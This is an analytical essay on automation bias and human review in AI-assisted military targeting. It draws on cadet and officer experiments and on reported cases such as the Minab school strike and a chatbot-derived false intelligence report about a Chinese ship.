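The participants could not look at the picture again and had to rely on memory. By the definition in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, that memory was the only evidence against the robot's answer, and they had reason to doubt it. Even so, deferring would have been sensible only if the robot was right more than 70 per cent of the time, and the participants never learned whether their choices were correct. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people who are unsure of themselves defer to a machine whose reliability they don't know, but weaker evidence about an officer who can replay the video.

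### Cadets, civilians and enemy aircraft

In 2022 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, and in May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin repeated it with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had either 10 or 7 seconds and could not fully see the aircraft.

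After a participant answered, an adviser usually recommended an answer, and the participant could then change their own. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They chose at random whether each recommendation was right, so about half were wrong.

Among the 9,000 adults, people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to algorithm aversion. People who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. The result for the most knowledgeable group is less certain, partly because only 25 of the 9,000 answered the quiz questions about AI correctly.

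For a fair comparison with the cadets, Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They then analysed the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Stated trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
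| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Predicted chance of following the AI when its advice is wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. The last row comes from that adjusted model. Its margins of error are fairly wide, at 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians.

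The figure of about 45 per cent needs more caution because the trial counts do not match the paper's description. *What is Human in Judgment?* says that the AI contradicted the participant's first answer in the trials analysed. But the 236 cadets did 1,180 easier rounds and had AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, or about 519, which is close to the 516 trials analysed. The same calculation for the civilians gives about 1,580, against 1,592 analysed. The shares therefore seem to cover all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the participant.

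If so, a cadet who answered correctly and then heard the AI confirm it counts as having "rejected" correct advice, because he did not switch. We can roughly correct for this. The advice would have been correct in about 258 of the cadets' trials, and the cadets switched in 29 of those. If their first answers were right as often as during practice, the AI contradicted them in only about 59 of the 258, so they accepted the correction about half the time. The same method gives about a fifth for civilians.

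These estimates are shaky because the practice rounds had no time limit. They do suggest, as Kahn and colleagues conclude, that both groups often refused good advice. But the nearly equal figures of 44 and 45 per cent do not establish that cadets and civilians were equally averse to taking it.

Refusing advice was also a good policy in this experiment, though the participants could not know it. The adviser was right half the time, so a cadet who was right 77 per cent of the time would have fallen to about 50 per cent by always following it. The civilians had less to lose because they scored 52 per cent during practice on a choice between two answers, barely better than chance. Some of them may have switched because they rightly doubted their own judgement.

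The cadets switched almost twice as often when the researchers had described the adviser as extensively tested, and whether it was an AI or a human made little difference. The civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' behaviour as a sign of better calibration, and in ordinary life it would be, since testing is usually evidence of reliability. But in the experiment the tested adviser was no more accurate than the untested one. Cadets who rely more on an adviser because they are told it was tested will also do so when the claim is false.

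The participants were cadets, who may behave differently from serving officers, and fewer than half of the 529 invited took part. The two surveys were three years apart, and chatbots became commonplace in between. Nobody's life depended on the answers. The researchers could not measure errors of omission, because participants always got a prompt before they could revise an answer. Kahn and colleagues think training may explain the cadets' better results but acknowledge they cannot prove it.

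The design probably also made automation bias rarer than it would be in a headquarters, because participants committed to an answer before they heard the advice. An officer reviewing a nomination usually sees the software's label first and may never form an independent opinion.

### What officers say about trust

A general score for trust in AI seems to be a poor guide to whether someone will follow a particular recommendation. The cadets and civilians expressed almost the same trust in AI, 0.61 and 0.59, yet the civilians followed wrong advice about twice as often. In the adjusted model, attitudes to AI also did not predict who would follow its advice. Some individual questions separated the groups better. More civilians agreed than disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by 27 percentage points, whereas more cadets disagreed than agreed, by 7 points.

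That limits what we can learn from surveys of more senior officers. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 to imagine a large war against a peer adversary. Each officer rated a series of AI-enabled technologies on a five-point scale from strong distrust to strong trust. The technologies varied randomly in nine respects, including precision, autonomy, civilian deaths and regulation, so Lushenko could estimate how much each affected the officers' trust. The table shows the ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

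| Feature of the technology | Higher trust | Lower trust |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Maximum: 0.70 | Moderate: 0.59 |
| Control | Shared between human and machine: 0.68 | Fully autonomous: 0.59 |
| Regulation | International: 0.67 | None: lower by about 0.09 |

Expected civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust, which fell to an average of 0.47 for technologies that would kill the most civilians. Whether the AI was on the ground, in the air or in space made no clear difference, nor did whether China or an ally had also adopted it. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, "no matter how good it is."

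These officers did not say they would defer to any machine, and they wanted more accuracy before they would trust a machine more. But Lushenko told them how precise each technology was, which a reviewer in the field may not know. Some ratings may express approval more than trust. An officer who gives a low score to a system that kills 2,000 civilians to save two soldiers may expect it to work as described and object to it for that reason. Since the officers reviewed no nominations, we cannot tell from their answers how often they would catch a wrong one.

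### When soldiers prefer a human source

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, is the largest experimental study of serving personnel. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel made strike decisions using a close replica of a targeting system in use. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

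Yahli Shereshevsky, a legal scholar and one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. More detailed information closed the gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

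He is right that many legal scholars have assumed automation bias without testing it, and these results count against the idea that soldiers automatically prefer a computer's word to a colleague's. They do not settle whether soldiers catch a computer's mistakes, because the reported results compare human with computer sources, not correct with wrong nominations. Suppose a reviewer approves 80 per cent of wrong nominations from human analysts and 70 per cent of wrong nominations from software. That reviewer trusts the software less but still approves most of its errors.

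The same problem affects the finding about explanations. More detail made participants more willing to approve the software's targets, and the abstract says it also promoted more thoughtful evaluation. But these results don't show whether participants approved more of the right targets or simply more targets, which is the important question for people near a target.

This also helps reconcile the Israeli results with Holbrook's. Holbrook and his colleagues measured whether people changed their minds after hearing a robot, with no human adviser for comparison. The Israeli researchers compared a machine with a human source. Both results can hold because a person can give too much weight to a machine's advice and still give more to a human's advice.

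People often become warier of algorithms when a mistake would be grave, which may explain the stronger aversion when collateral damage is high. But a soldier who hesitates to approve a strike expected to kill many civilians may be doing exactly what the law requires, and one cannot call that hesitation aversion without knowing whether the recommendation was sound. Overruling a machine that is right can be as deadly as automation bias. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected a correct identification by the Aegis system and shot down an airliner.

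### When a better machine lets more errors through

If steady success makes people check less, a more reliable machine could in principle lead to more mistakes. Let *e* be the share of nominations that are wrong and *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches. The share of nominations that are wrong but still approved is then *e* × (1 − *d*). The table applies this formula to 1,000 nominations, using made-up figures.

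| Software and reviewer | Wrong nominations | Share caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old software, fairly alert reviewer | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| Old software, very alert reviewer | 100 | 95% | 5 |
| New software, complacent reviewer | 20 | 20% | 16 |

The new software makes 20 errors where the old software made 100, but the reviewer now misses four in five of them, so 16 get through. That is fewer than the 40 that got through if the previous reviewer was only fairly alert, but more than the 5 that got through if the previous reviewer was very alert.

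At worst, a complacent reviewer catches nothing, and every error the new software makes gets through. Better software is therefore sure to reduce the number of errors that get through if it makes fewer alone than the old software and its reviewer let through together. In the example, new software that makes fewer than 5 errors per 1,000 would be an improvement even over the old software checked by the very alert reviewer. Above that level, the result depends on how far the reviewer's attention declines.

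In the engine-fire experiment, three-quarters of pilots shut down the wrong engine when the automated checklist was wrong, compared with one-quarter with a traditional checklist. As a rough estimate, if pilots made no mistakes when the automated checklist was right, it would reduce wrong shutdowns overall as long as it was wrong in fewer than one fire in three. A machine can therefore be worth having even if automation bias is severe in the cases where the machine fails.

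Total error probably falls in most cases as software improves, because a large gain in accuracy outweighs a moderate loss of attention. The likely exceptions are cases where reviewers used to be very good, or where the software works steadily for months and then meets conditions it was not built for. Suppose the software's error rate is 1 per cent in clear weather and 10 per cent in haze. In haze, a reviewer who learned in clear weather to catch only a fifth of errors will let through 8 wrong nominations in every 100, while one who still catches 60 per cent will let through 4. It is uncertain how steeply military reviewers' attention declines. The West Point researchers kept the advice right about half the time throughout, and Holbrook and his colleagues used random advice, so neither experiment shows how months of nearly perfect software would affect an officer's attention.

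The number of mistaken strikes can rise even when the error rate falls. Shereshevsky imagines that human analysts find 100 legitimate targets a year and an AI system finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If the force attacked every target its reviewers approved, and they let through 40 errors per 1,000 nominations, the analysts' nominations would lead to 4 mistaken strikes a year. If the reviewers let through only 16 errors per 1,000, the AI system's nominations would still lead to 292.

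## How speed reduces the time for review

When software nominates more targets and the number of reviewers stays the same, each nomination gets less attention. The average time available for each one is

*t* = *R* × *H* / *N*

where *R* is the number of reviewers, *H* is the hours each of them works, and *N* is the number of nominations they have to get through.

Suppose a force has 1,000 nominations to review in a day, and 100 of them are wrong. The table compares a long review with a short one, using made-up catch rates.

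| Time per nomination | Total staff time | Errors caught | Errors approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 167 person-hours | 60 | 40 |
| 20 seconds | 5.6 person-hours | 5 | 95 |

Journalists reported that some reviews in Gaza lasted 20 seconds, but Kahn and colleagues think early accounts of reviews lasting only seconds were probably incorrect.

The longer review takes about 161 more person-hours and catches 55 more errors, or about three hours of staff time for each additional error. Finishing the longer review in a day would take 21 people working eight-hour shifts at seven desks. A force that can strike hundreds of targets a day can presumably find 21 reviewers, so a 20-second review may be a staffing choice as well as a demand of battle.

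Nominations can arrive in bursts, which the average doesn't show. Seven desks can clear 42 nominations an hour at ten minutes each, which is just enough if 1,000 arrive evenly over the day. If 200 arrive at once, the last of them waits nearly five hours for a decision. That delay matters little if the target is a bunker, but a mobile rocket launcher may have moved by then. The commander has to find more reviewers, risk losing the launcher, or shorten the reviews.

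Reviewers can also spend more time on some nominations than on others. Suppose 800 of the nominations are isolated military vehicles and 200 are targets in towns, which account for 80 of the 100 errors. If reviewers spend 20 seconds on each isolated vehicle and ten minutes on each target in a town, they catch 49 errors in 38 person-hours. That is most of the benefit of reviewing every target for ten minutes, in less than a quarter of the time. But it depends on sorting the nominations correctly. If software sorts them and mistakes a farmyard for open country, reviewers will spend only 20 seconds on a target there.

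### When more reviewers cannot help

Extra staff can shorten a queue, but they cannot add to the time available to assess an incoming missile. In 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft that it had mistaken for an enemy missile. According to ARI, the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact.

When speed leaves little time for review, people have to do most of their judging beforehand. According to an article on the national security website War on the Rocks, automated air defences complete engagements without human intervention only within a narrow range of conditions that people set in advance.

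After the Tornado incident, the US Army tried to restore a human step by having crews put their launchers on standby, so that someone had to act deliberately before the battery could fire. According to ARI, a tactical director then ordered launchers back to ready status, meaning only to prepare them, and the system engaged automatically. It was the second time in the war that a Patriot battery had hit friendly forces. The director either did not know the order would have this effect or forgot it under pressure. He had in effect approved an attack without knowing it, and a longer pause would have helped only if he had used it to find out what his order would do.

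ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for time-critical defence. It argues that people need roughly three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation and gain little after about seven. These figures draw partly on a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. A driver looking up at a road faces a much simpler question than an officer deciding whether a house is empty. ARI also says that the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless with ten seconds or less, which suggests that five seconds is too short. It presents the rule as a precondition for human judgement and accepts that the rule would not guarantee that judgement.

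Once jamming has cut a drone's link, extra reviewers don't help, even if the target is moving slowly. ARI considers jamming the strongest military case for autonomy.

Practice in Ukraine seems to vary. Semafor reported on jammed drones that choose their own targets, but every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it left the final strike decision to an operator. An operator can keep that decision by selecting a particular truck while the link still works and letting the drone follow it. If the drone flies at 20 metres a second and loses its link 600 metres away, the approval is 30 seconds old when the drone strikes. If it loses the link 10 kilometres away, the approval is more than eight minutes old, and a family could have climbed into the truck. If the link fails before the operator has selected a target, only the limits set before launch restrict what the drone can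 strike.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel began their attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. Military Times, citing the Washington Post, reports that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and that the Maven Smart System generated hundreds of strike coordinates in that time.

The War on the Rocks article converts this rate into "roughly eighty-six seconds per targeting decision". The division is correct, since a day has 86,400 seconds, but the result is the average interval between strikes. That interval equals the review time only if one reviewer handled all the targets in turn that day. With seven reviewers working at all times, each target could have had about ten minutes.

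Much of the review could also have taken place before the war. Military Times suggests that many of Iran's military installations were fixed and poorly concealed, and staff can study a fixed installation for months. The facts can change between an early review and the strike, but such a review would still make the 86-second figure largely irrelevant for those targets.

The actual review time could also have been shorter than 86 seconds. Reviewers have to look at the nominations they reject as well as those they approve, so if they rejected half, they had 2,000 to consider. If a single commander had to approve every strike that day, she would have had at most 86 seconds for each, even without stopping to eat or sleep.

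The strike rate is therefore a rough measure of the reviewers' workload, not of how well they did the work. Judging the review would require knowing how many people took part, when they started, how many nominations they rejected and how many of the approved ones were wrong. Members of Congress asked whether a person had verified the school in Minab as a target, and the number of strikes that day doesn't show whether anyone had.

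Reviewing 1,000 fixed targets for ten minutes each takes 167 person-hours, which is a small amount of work for the American armed forces. If reviewers had much less than ten minutes per target, the speed of the war is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Military Times, citing Politico, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had recently cut the staff of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90 per cent. Those employees did not necessarily review targets, but the cut shows that the speed of events was not the only reason the Pentagon was short of staff for protecting civilians.

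### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known figure for Maven's speed comes from exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system, using interviews and a visit to an exercise. It reports that the corps, with about 20 people, matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff and which many regard as the most efficient in American history.

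Without Maven, Probasco writes, staff collect and process data, match munitions to targets and request permission by hand, with many chances for error. Software that passes a set of coordinates from one office to the next can replace much of this work without shortening anyone's review, so each person is not necessarily reviewing targets a hundred times faster. The software may even prevent some mistakes, such as a mistyped digit.

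But the comparison is also no evidence that review remained as good. Probasco deliberately leaves out operational details of the system, and the comparison covers targeting efficiency, not the share of wrong nominations that the 20 people or the 2,000 caught. An exercise is also easier than a war in one important respect, because the organisers know what the targets are.

Army leaders hope to use Maven to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people made all of them, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. To give each decision ten minutes, the army would need 167 people working at once. Under the plan, firing units would make the decisions, so the work may be spread over far more than 20 people. Whether the army can review 1,000 decisions an hour carefully depends on how many people share the work.

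### What hurried people do with advice

The 60 and 5 per cent catch rates in the first table are only illustrations. Experiments on time pressure give some idea of how real people behave, but none of those described here tested soldiers choosing targets.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked 316 people to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by working through logical rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent of the time and a wrong one 20 per cent of the time. Half of the conditions had on-screen timers, including one that recommended finishing each puzzle within 60 seconds. In each cell of the table, the first number is for people without timers and the second is for people with them.

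| When people saw the AI's advice | Time per puzzle | Followed advice that was wrong or second-best | Average score, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 86 s, 44 s | – | 0.66, 0.51 |
| Before answering | 76 s, 41 s | 41%, 59% | 0.77, 0.74 |
| After giving a first answer | 79 s, 55 s | 36%, 44% | 0.79, 0.76 |

Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first followed poor advice much more often. The increase was smaller and less certain among those who had to answer before seeing the advice. The advice was also most useful to people in a hurry, who scored 0.74 with it and only 0.51 without, so a commander who looked only at the average score might conclude that hurrying did little harm. For a reviewer whose job is to catch the machine's mistakes, how often people followed poor advice matters more than the average score.

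In an earlier experiment by the same team, 159 people alternated between periods with and without timers. The increase was small and could have been due to chance. One reason may be that people kept much of their faster pace after the timer disappeared. If reviewers behave the same way, a staff that learns to work quickly during the first days of a war may not slow down when the queue gets shorter.

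Time pressure affects experienced professionals too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. In about 7 per cent of the assisted judgements, an expert who had been right alone adopted a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. An earlier paper, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (fully agreeing with it). Average reliance was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. Both papers cover 560 judgements on the same task, so they probably describe the same experiment and should not count as separate confirmation.

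*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports an experiment in which 129 people saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. The participants said whether the faces belonged to the same person, saw the answer of a system that they knew to be right 92.3 per cent of the time, and could then change their own answer. They changed it in 17.7 per cent of trials after seeing the faces for two seconds and in 14.8 per cent after ten. Changing their answers more often after less time was mostly sensible, since they made more mistakes when they had seen the faces only briefly.

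The researchers did not find that people accepted significantly more of the system's errors under time pressure. But the system made only two errors in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference. When the system was wrong, its answer reduced people's accuracy by 44 per cent when they had two seconds and by 31 per cent when they had ten. An earlier version of the experiment, with easier faces, had found no significant effects.

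Other results are mixed, and more time does not guarantee a better check. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave 45 novices either five or ten seconds to find guns and knives in X-ray images. Those with five seconds missed more weapons, but did not clearly depend more on an automatic aid that was right 85 per cent of the time. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), time pressure made people worse at telling good advice from bad. People who stood to lose money took 40 per cent longer over their first answers but did not use the advice any better.

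One explanation that fits many of these results is that people who run out of time tend to keep the answer they already have. That is the machine's answer if it came first, but it may be their own if they had already committed to one. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and others in which people answered first, and having less time to consider the advice afterwards usually made them rely on it less. The face-matching experiment is consistent with this explanation, because it shortened the time for looking at the faces and so weakened people's own answers. The luggage experiment fits less well, since the aid's recommendation came first there too.

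If the explanation is right, time pressure is particularly risky in target review, because officers usually see a nomination before they have formed their own view. The size of the added risk is unknown, because the West Point cadets had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft and there was no comparison group with ten minutes.

### Where the saved time goes

Software that does routine work could give people more time to think, or let them process more targets. Suppose 20 staff work eight hours each, a total of 9,600 minutes. Each target nomination takes 110 minutes to prepare and 10 minutes to review. New software cuts preparation to 6 minutes.

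| What the force does | Nominations per day | Staff time to review each one |
|---|---|---|
| Works without the software | 80 | 10 minutes |
| Keeps the number of nominations the same | 80 | 114 minutes |
| Keeps the review time the same | 600 | 10 minutes |
| Raises the number of nominations further | 1,500 | 24 seconds |

The software makes all three of the lower rows possible, and the commander's targets for output determine which one the force ends up in.

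The table is also based on the assumption that analysts who no longer prepare nominations can review them instead, but they may often lack the authority or the legal training. If one commander has to approve every nomination, the time the software saves her staff doesn't give her more time for review. In an eight-hour day, she has 6 minutes for each of 80 nominations, 48 seconds for each of 600 and 19 seconds for each of 1,500.

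Public evidence suggests that armed forces use much of the time they save to attack more targets. The American army has a goal for output of 1,000 decisions an hour. Kahn and colleagues write that software such as Maven is a key part of how the United States could attack thousands of Iranian targets in a short period. This doesn't prove that reviews became shorter, because nobody has published review times from before and after Maven's introduction. A force that hired enough reviewers could attack more targets and still review each one for longer.

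The claim that AI gives people time to think is more convincing for a single target that will soon move. Kahn and colleagues report that during the Iran war Maven got information to senior commanders in minutes, which used to take hours or days. Suppose a launcher will leave the farmhouse in an hour. If the report takes 50 minutes to reach the commander, she has 10 minutes to decide. If it takes 5 minutes, she has 55, and can ask for another look at the house. But she loses that advantage if ten other reports arrive at the same time.

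Some decisions need time for review even when the target's identity is certain. The War on the Rocks article describes a hypothetical senior enemy commander in a crowded district, whom a force could lawfully attack. He is also in contact with a faction that is secretly exploring a ceasefire, and he is about to move. Under British doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. Faster image recognition would bring the case to them sooner but would not settle whether the force should strike.

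The article proposes that reviewers use AI too, to find relevant precedents and argue against each nomination. This might improve review by giving a hurried officer an objection to weigh against the software's recommendation. The article concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves. If each of 1,000 daily nominations came with one objection that took five minutes to resolve, the force would need another 83 person-hours a day. Without more staff, officers would have to dismiss most of the objections unread.

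## What the approver is able to check

More time helps a reviewer catch a mistake only if they have access to information that could reveal it. If software nominates a clinic as a target because an old record lists it as a barracks, and the reviewer checks the nomination against the same record, checking for ten minutes is no more likely to reveal the error than checking for ten seconds.

Suppose 1,000 civilian sites have ended up on a list of possible targets. Software screens the list and misses 100 of them, or 10 per cent. A reviewer then examines those 100. The chance that a civilian site gets past both is

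*P*(both miss) = *P*(software misses) × *P*(reviewer misses | software missed)

Two checks are independent if a miss by one does not make a miss by the other more likely. If the software misses 100 of 1,000 sites, an independent reviewer who also misses 10 per cent lets through 10 of those 100, or 1 per cent of all the sites. But if the software missed the 100 because of faulty records, and the reviewer has only those records to check against, all 100 get through.

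Most real reviews are probably somewhere in between. The table is based on the assumptions that some of the software's misses come from a record the reviewers also read, and that each reviewer independently catches nine in ten of the rest.

| Misses that come from the shared record | Sites that get past one reviewer | Sites that get past two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 of 100 | 19 | About 11 |
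| 50 of 100 | 55 | About 51 |
| 100 of 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the second row, a third reviewer would catch less than one more site on average, because nearly all the remaining errors are in the record. An analyst working from a new photograph would help more, even if they missed half of all errors. They would cut the 100 sites in the last row to 50, which no number of careful reviewers could do using the old record.

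### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that there is no final count of the dead and gives Iranian state media's figure of 168. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, and that independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. A June Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), gives nearly 200 dead, an estimated 120 of them children. The counts of children vary much less than the totals.

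The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), an elite branch of Iran's military. Amnesty International found that a wall separating the school from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Military Times. According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, a 2018 satellite picture showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had its own website.

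Most of what is publicly known about the targeting comes from anonymous officials. Bloomberg interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials for an investigation it published in September 2026, and other outlets have relayed its findings. Officials told Bloomberg that the main American targeting database still listed the site as an IRGC facility.

According to the Los Angeles Times, at least one analyst had noticed the change and wrote about it in 2019 in a digital tool that was not connected to the targeting database, and the information never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database.

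That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people entering data by hand. In 2020 the audit agency GAO described it as "unable to meet current needs". Its replacement is years behind schedule, so current Pentagon doctrine still treats MIDB as the authority for both target lists and no-strike lists. The no-strike list loses some of its protective value because one error in MIDB can affect both lists. If staff enter a school only as a military facility, it will be on the list of possible targets and not on the no-strike list, and comparing the two will reveal no conflict.

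The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's findings, reports that diplomatic negotiations collapsed shortly before the attack, leaving staff only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets. The shortage of time is only part of the explanation, because the school was a fixed building that analysts had examined repeatedly over the previous seven years, and the correction could have been made in any of them. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence.

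Several checks might still have stopped the strike. The table's middle column draws on the Los Angeles Times, The New Indian Express and Hindustan Times, and the last column is inferred from how each check works.

| Check | What officials and reporters say about it | Could it have exposed the outdated entry? |
|---|---|---|
| Target vetting, an optional review of the intelligence behind a target | Central Command vetted targets before the war, but questions remain about whether commanders followed the procedures | Yes, if it included recent pictures |
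| No-strike list | The Pentagon keeps it in the same database | Only if somebody had listed the school separately |
| Review by imagery specialists, legal advisers and commanders | Confidence in the military classification remained high at every stage | Only if somebody looked beyond the database |
| Central Command's civilian-harm team | After the Pentagon cut it from ten people to one, no member reviewed the site | Yes, if the team had looked into how people used the building |
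| Maven Smart System | Some staff expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence | Only if it compared the entry with other sources |

The high confidence at every stage can be misleading if the reviewers relied on the same information. If four reviewers each missed 10 per cent of errors independently, only one error in 10,000 would get past all of them, so a commander with four approvals would have good reason to feel confident. But if all four relied on one database entry, their agreement would be no more reliable than that entry.

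It is less clear what the imagery specialists could have seen. According to NDTV, the New York Times reported that targeting staff used satellite pictures that were seven years old and did not show the school. Pictures of that age would date from about early 2019, when the football pitch and painted walls were already there. The military's pictures may have been older or less detailed than the reports suggest, or they may have shown a school that nobody recognised. More time to study the pictures would have helped only if they showed the school, in which case ten unhurried minutes might have been enough.

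### Whether the software was at fault

The published accounts do not establish that software chose the school by itself. According to Military Times, former military officials told Semafor that "Humans — not AI — are to blame" because people had supplied Maven with outdated data. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, also thought the missiles had simply gone to the coordinates they were given, though he had no inside knowledge of the strike.

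Palantir, which makes Maven, denies responsibility. According to Hindustan Times, it says that supplying the data and finding flaws in the intelligence are not its job, and that there is no evidence that its software caused the mistake. It has since built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target.

Palantir's denial is consistent with the officials' claim that some personnel relied on Maven too much. If the company did not intend Maven to detect faulty intelligence, staff who expected it to do so were relying on it for a task outside its purpose. A planner may have skipped a check because he thought the software did it, while the software's makers thought the military was responsible for it. Software can contribute to a disaster this way without malfunctioning.

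The former officials are probably right that a human made the original mistake, but that doesn't settle whether people would have checked the entry more carefully without Maven. To find out, investigators would have to establish who expected the software to check the data, and whether those people had checked it themselves before they had Maven. The Pentagon may already know. According to the Los Angeles Times, the general in charge of its inquiry submitted his findings in April, but the Pentagon had not published them when The New Indian Express described the case in late September.

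### The United Nations findings

The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran published its own conclusions on 17 September 2026. According to Daily Sabah's *UN investigators find evidence of likely US war crimes in Iran*, the mission put the toll at more than 150 dead, including about 120 children. It found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

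The mission concluded that the school was clearly identifiable and was the intended point of impact, so the missiles had not strayed from the naval complex next door. MyJoyOnline's *UN experts find ‘reasonable grounds’ to believe US strikes killed 177 civilians* adds that the mission cited survivors who said missiles struck the school twice. A force can aim at a building without knowing it is a school, and the mission found that the Americans were reckless, attacking while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", as Reuters reports in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. President Trump said in June that nobody attacked the school purposefully, but even if that is true, the attack could still have been reckless.

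Reuters also reports that, according to the mission, the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and failed to verify it adequately. The accounts based on Bloomberg do not include this detail. It may be compatible with the outdated database entry, since an officer who believes a building belongs to the IRGC will more readily believe that an IRGC commander is inside. If that happened, the report about the commander would have looked like independent evidence for the target, even though it depended partly on the same mistake.

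The mission is independent of the Pentagon, but its evidence for American responsibility included media reports about the military's preliminary inquiry. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) quotes a passage attributing the outdated-intelligence explanation to civil society organisations, which considered it the most likely. The UN report is therefore better evidence of what anyone could see at the school than of what officers at Central Command knew.

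Gulf News reports that the White House called the Human Rights Council's work "unserious nonsense" and that the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. Neither response explains why the building was on the target list.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report indicated it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. CNN reported this on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

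Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives CNN's account of how the mistake spread:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the result into the standard format of an intelligence report, and then circulated it.
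4. Commanders began preparing to intercept the ship.

The third step may have done as much damage as the second. Military decision-makers are used to treating reports in that format as reliable. They might view a chatbot's answer on a screen with some suspicion, but the same answer under official headings looks like the work of trained analysts who have compared their sources. The formatting added no evidence, and it probably made readers less likely to ask where the claim came from.

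Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials decided to examine the report more closely. They then discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the material. It is not known who asked for the closer look, why, or what they compared the report with. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, notes that CNN's story does not explain exactly how the error came to light. CNN also could not determine what the ship was carrying, so the claim that the report was entirely false rests on CNN's sources.

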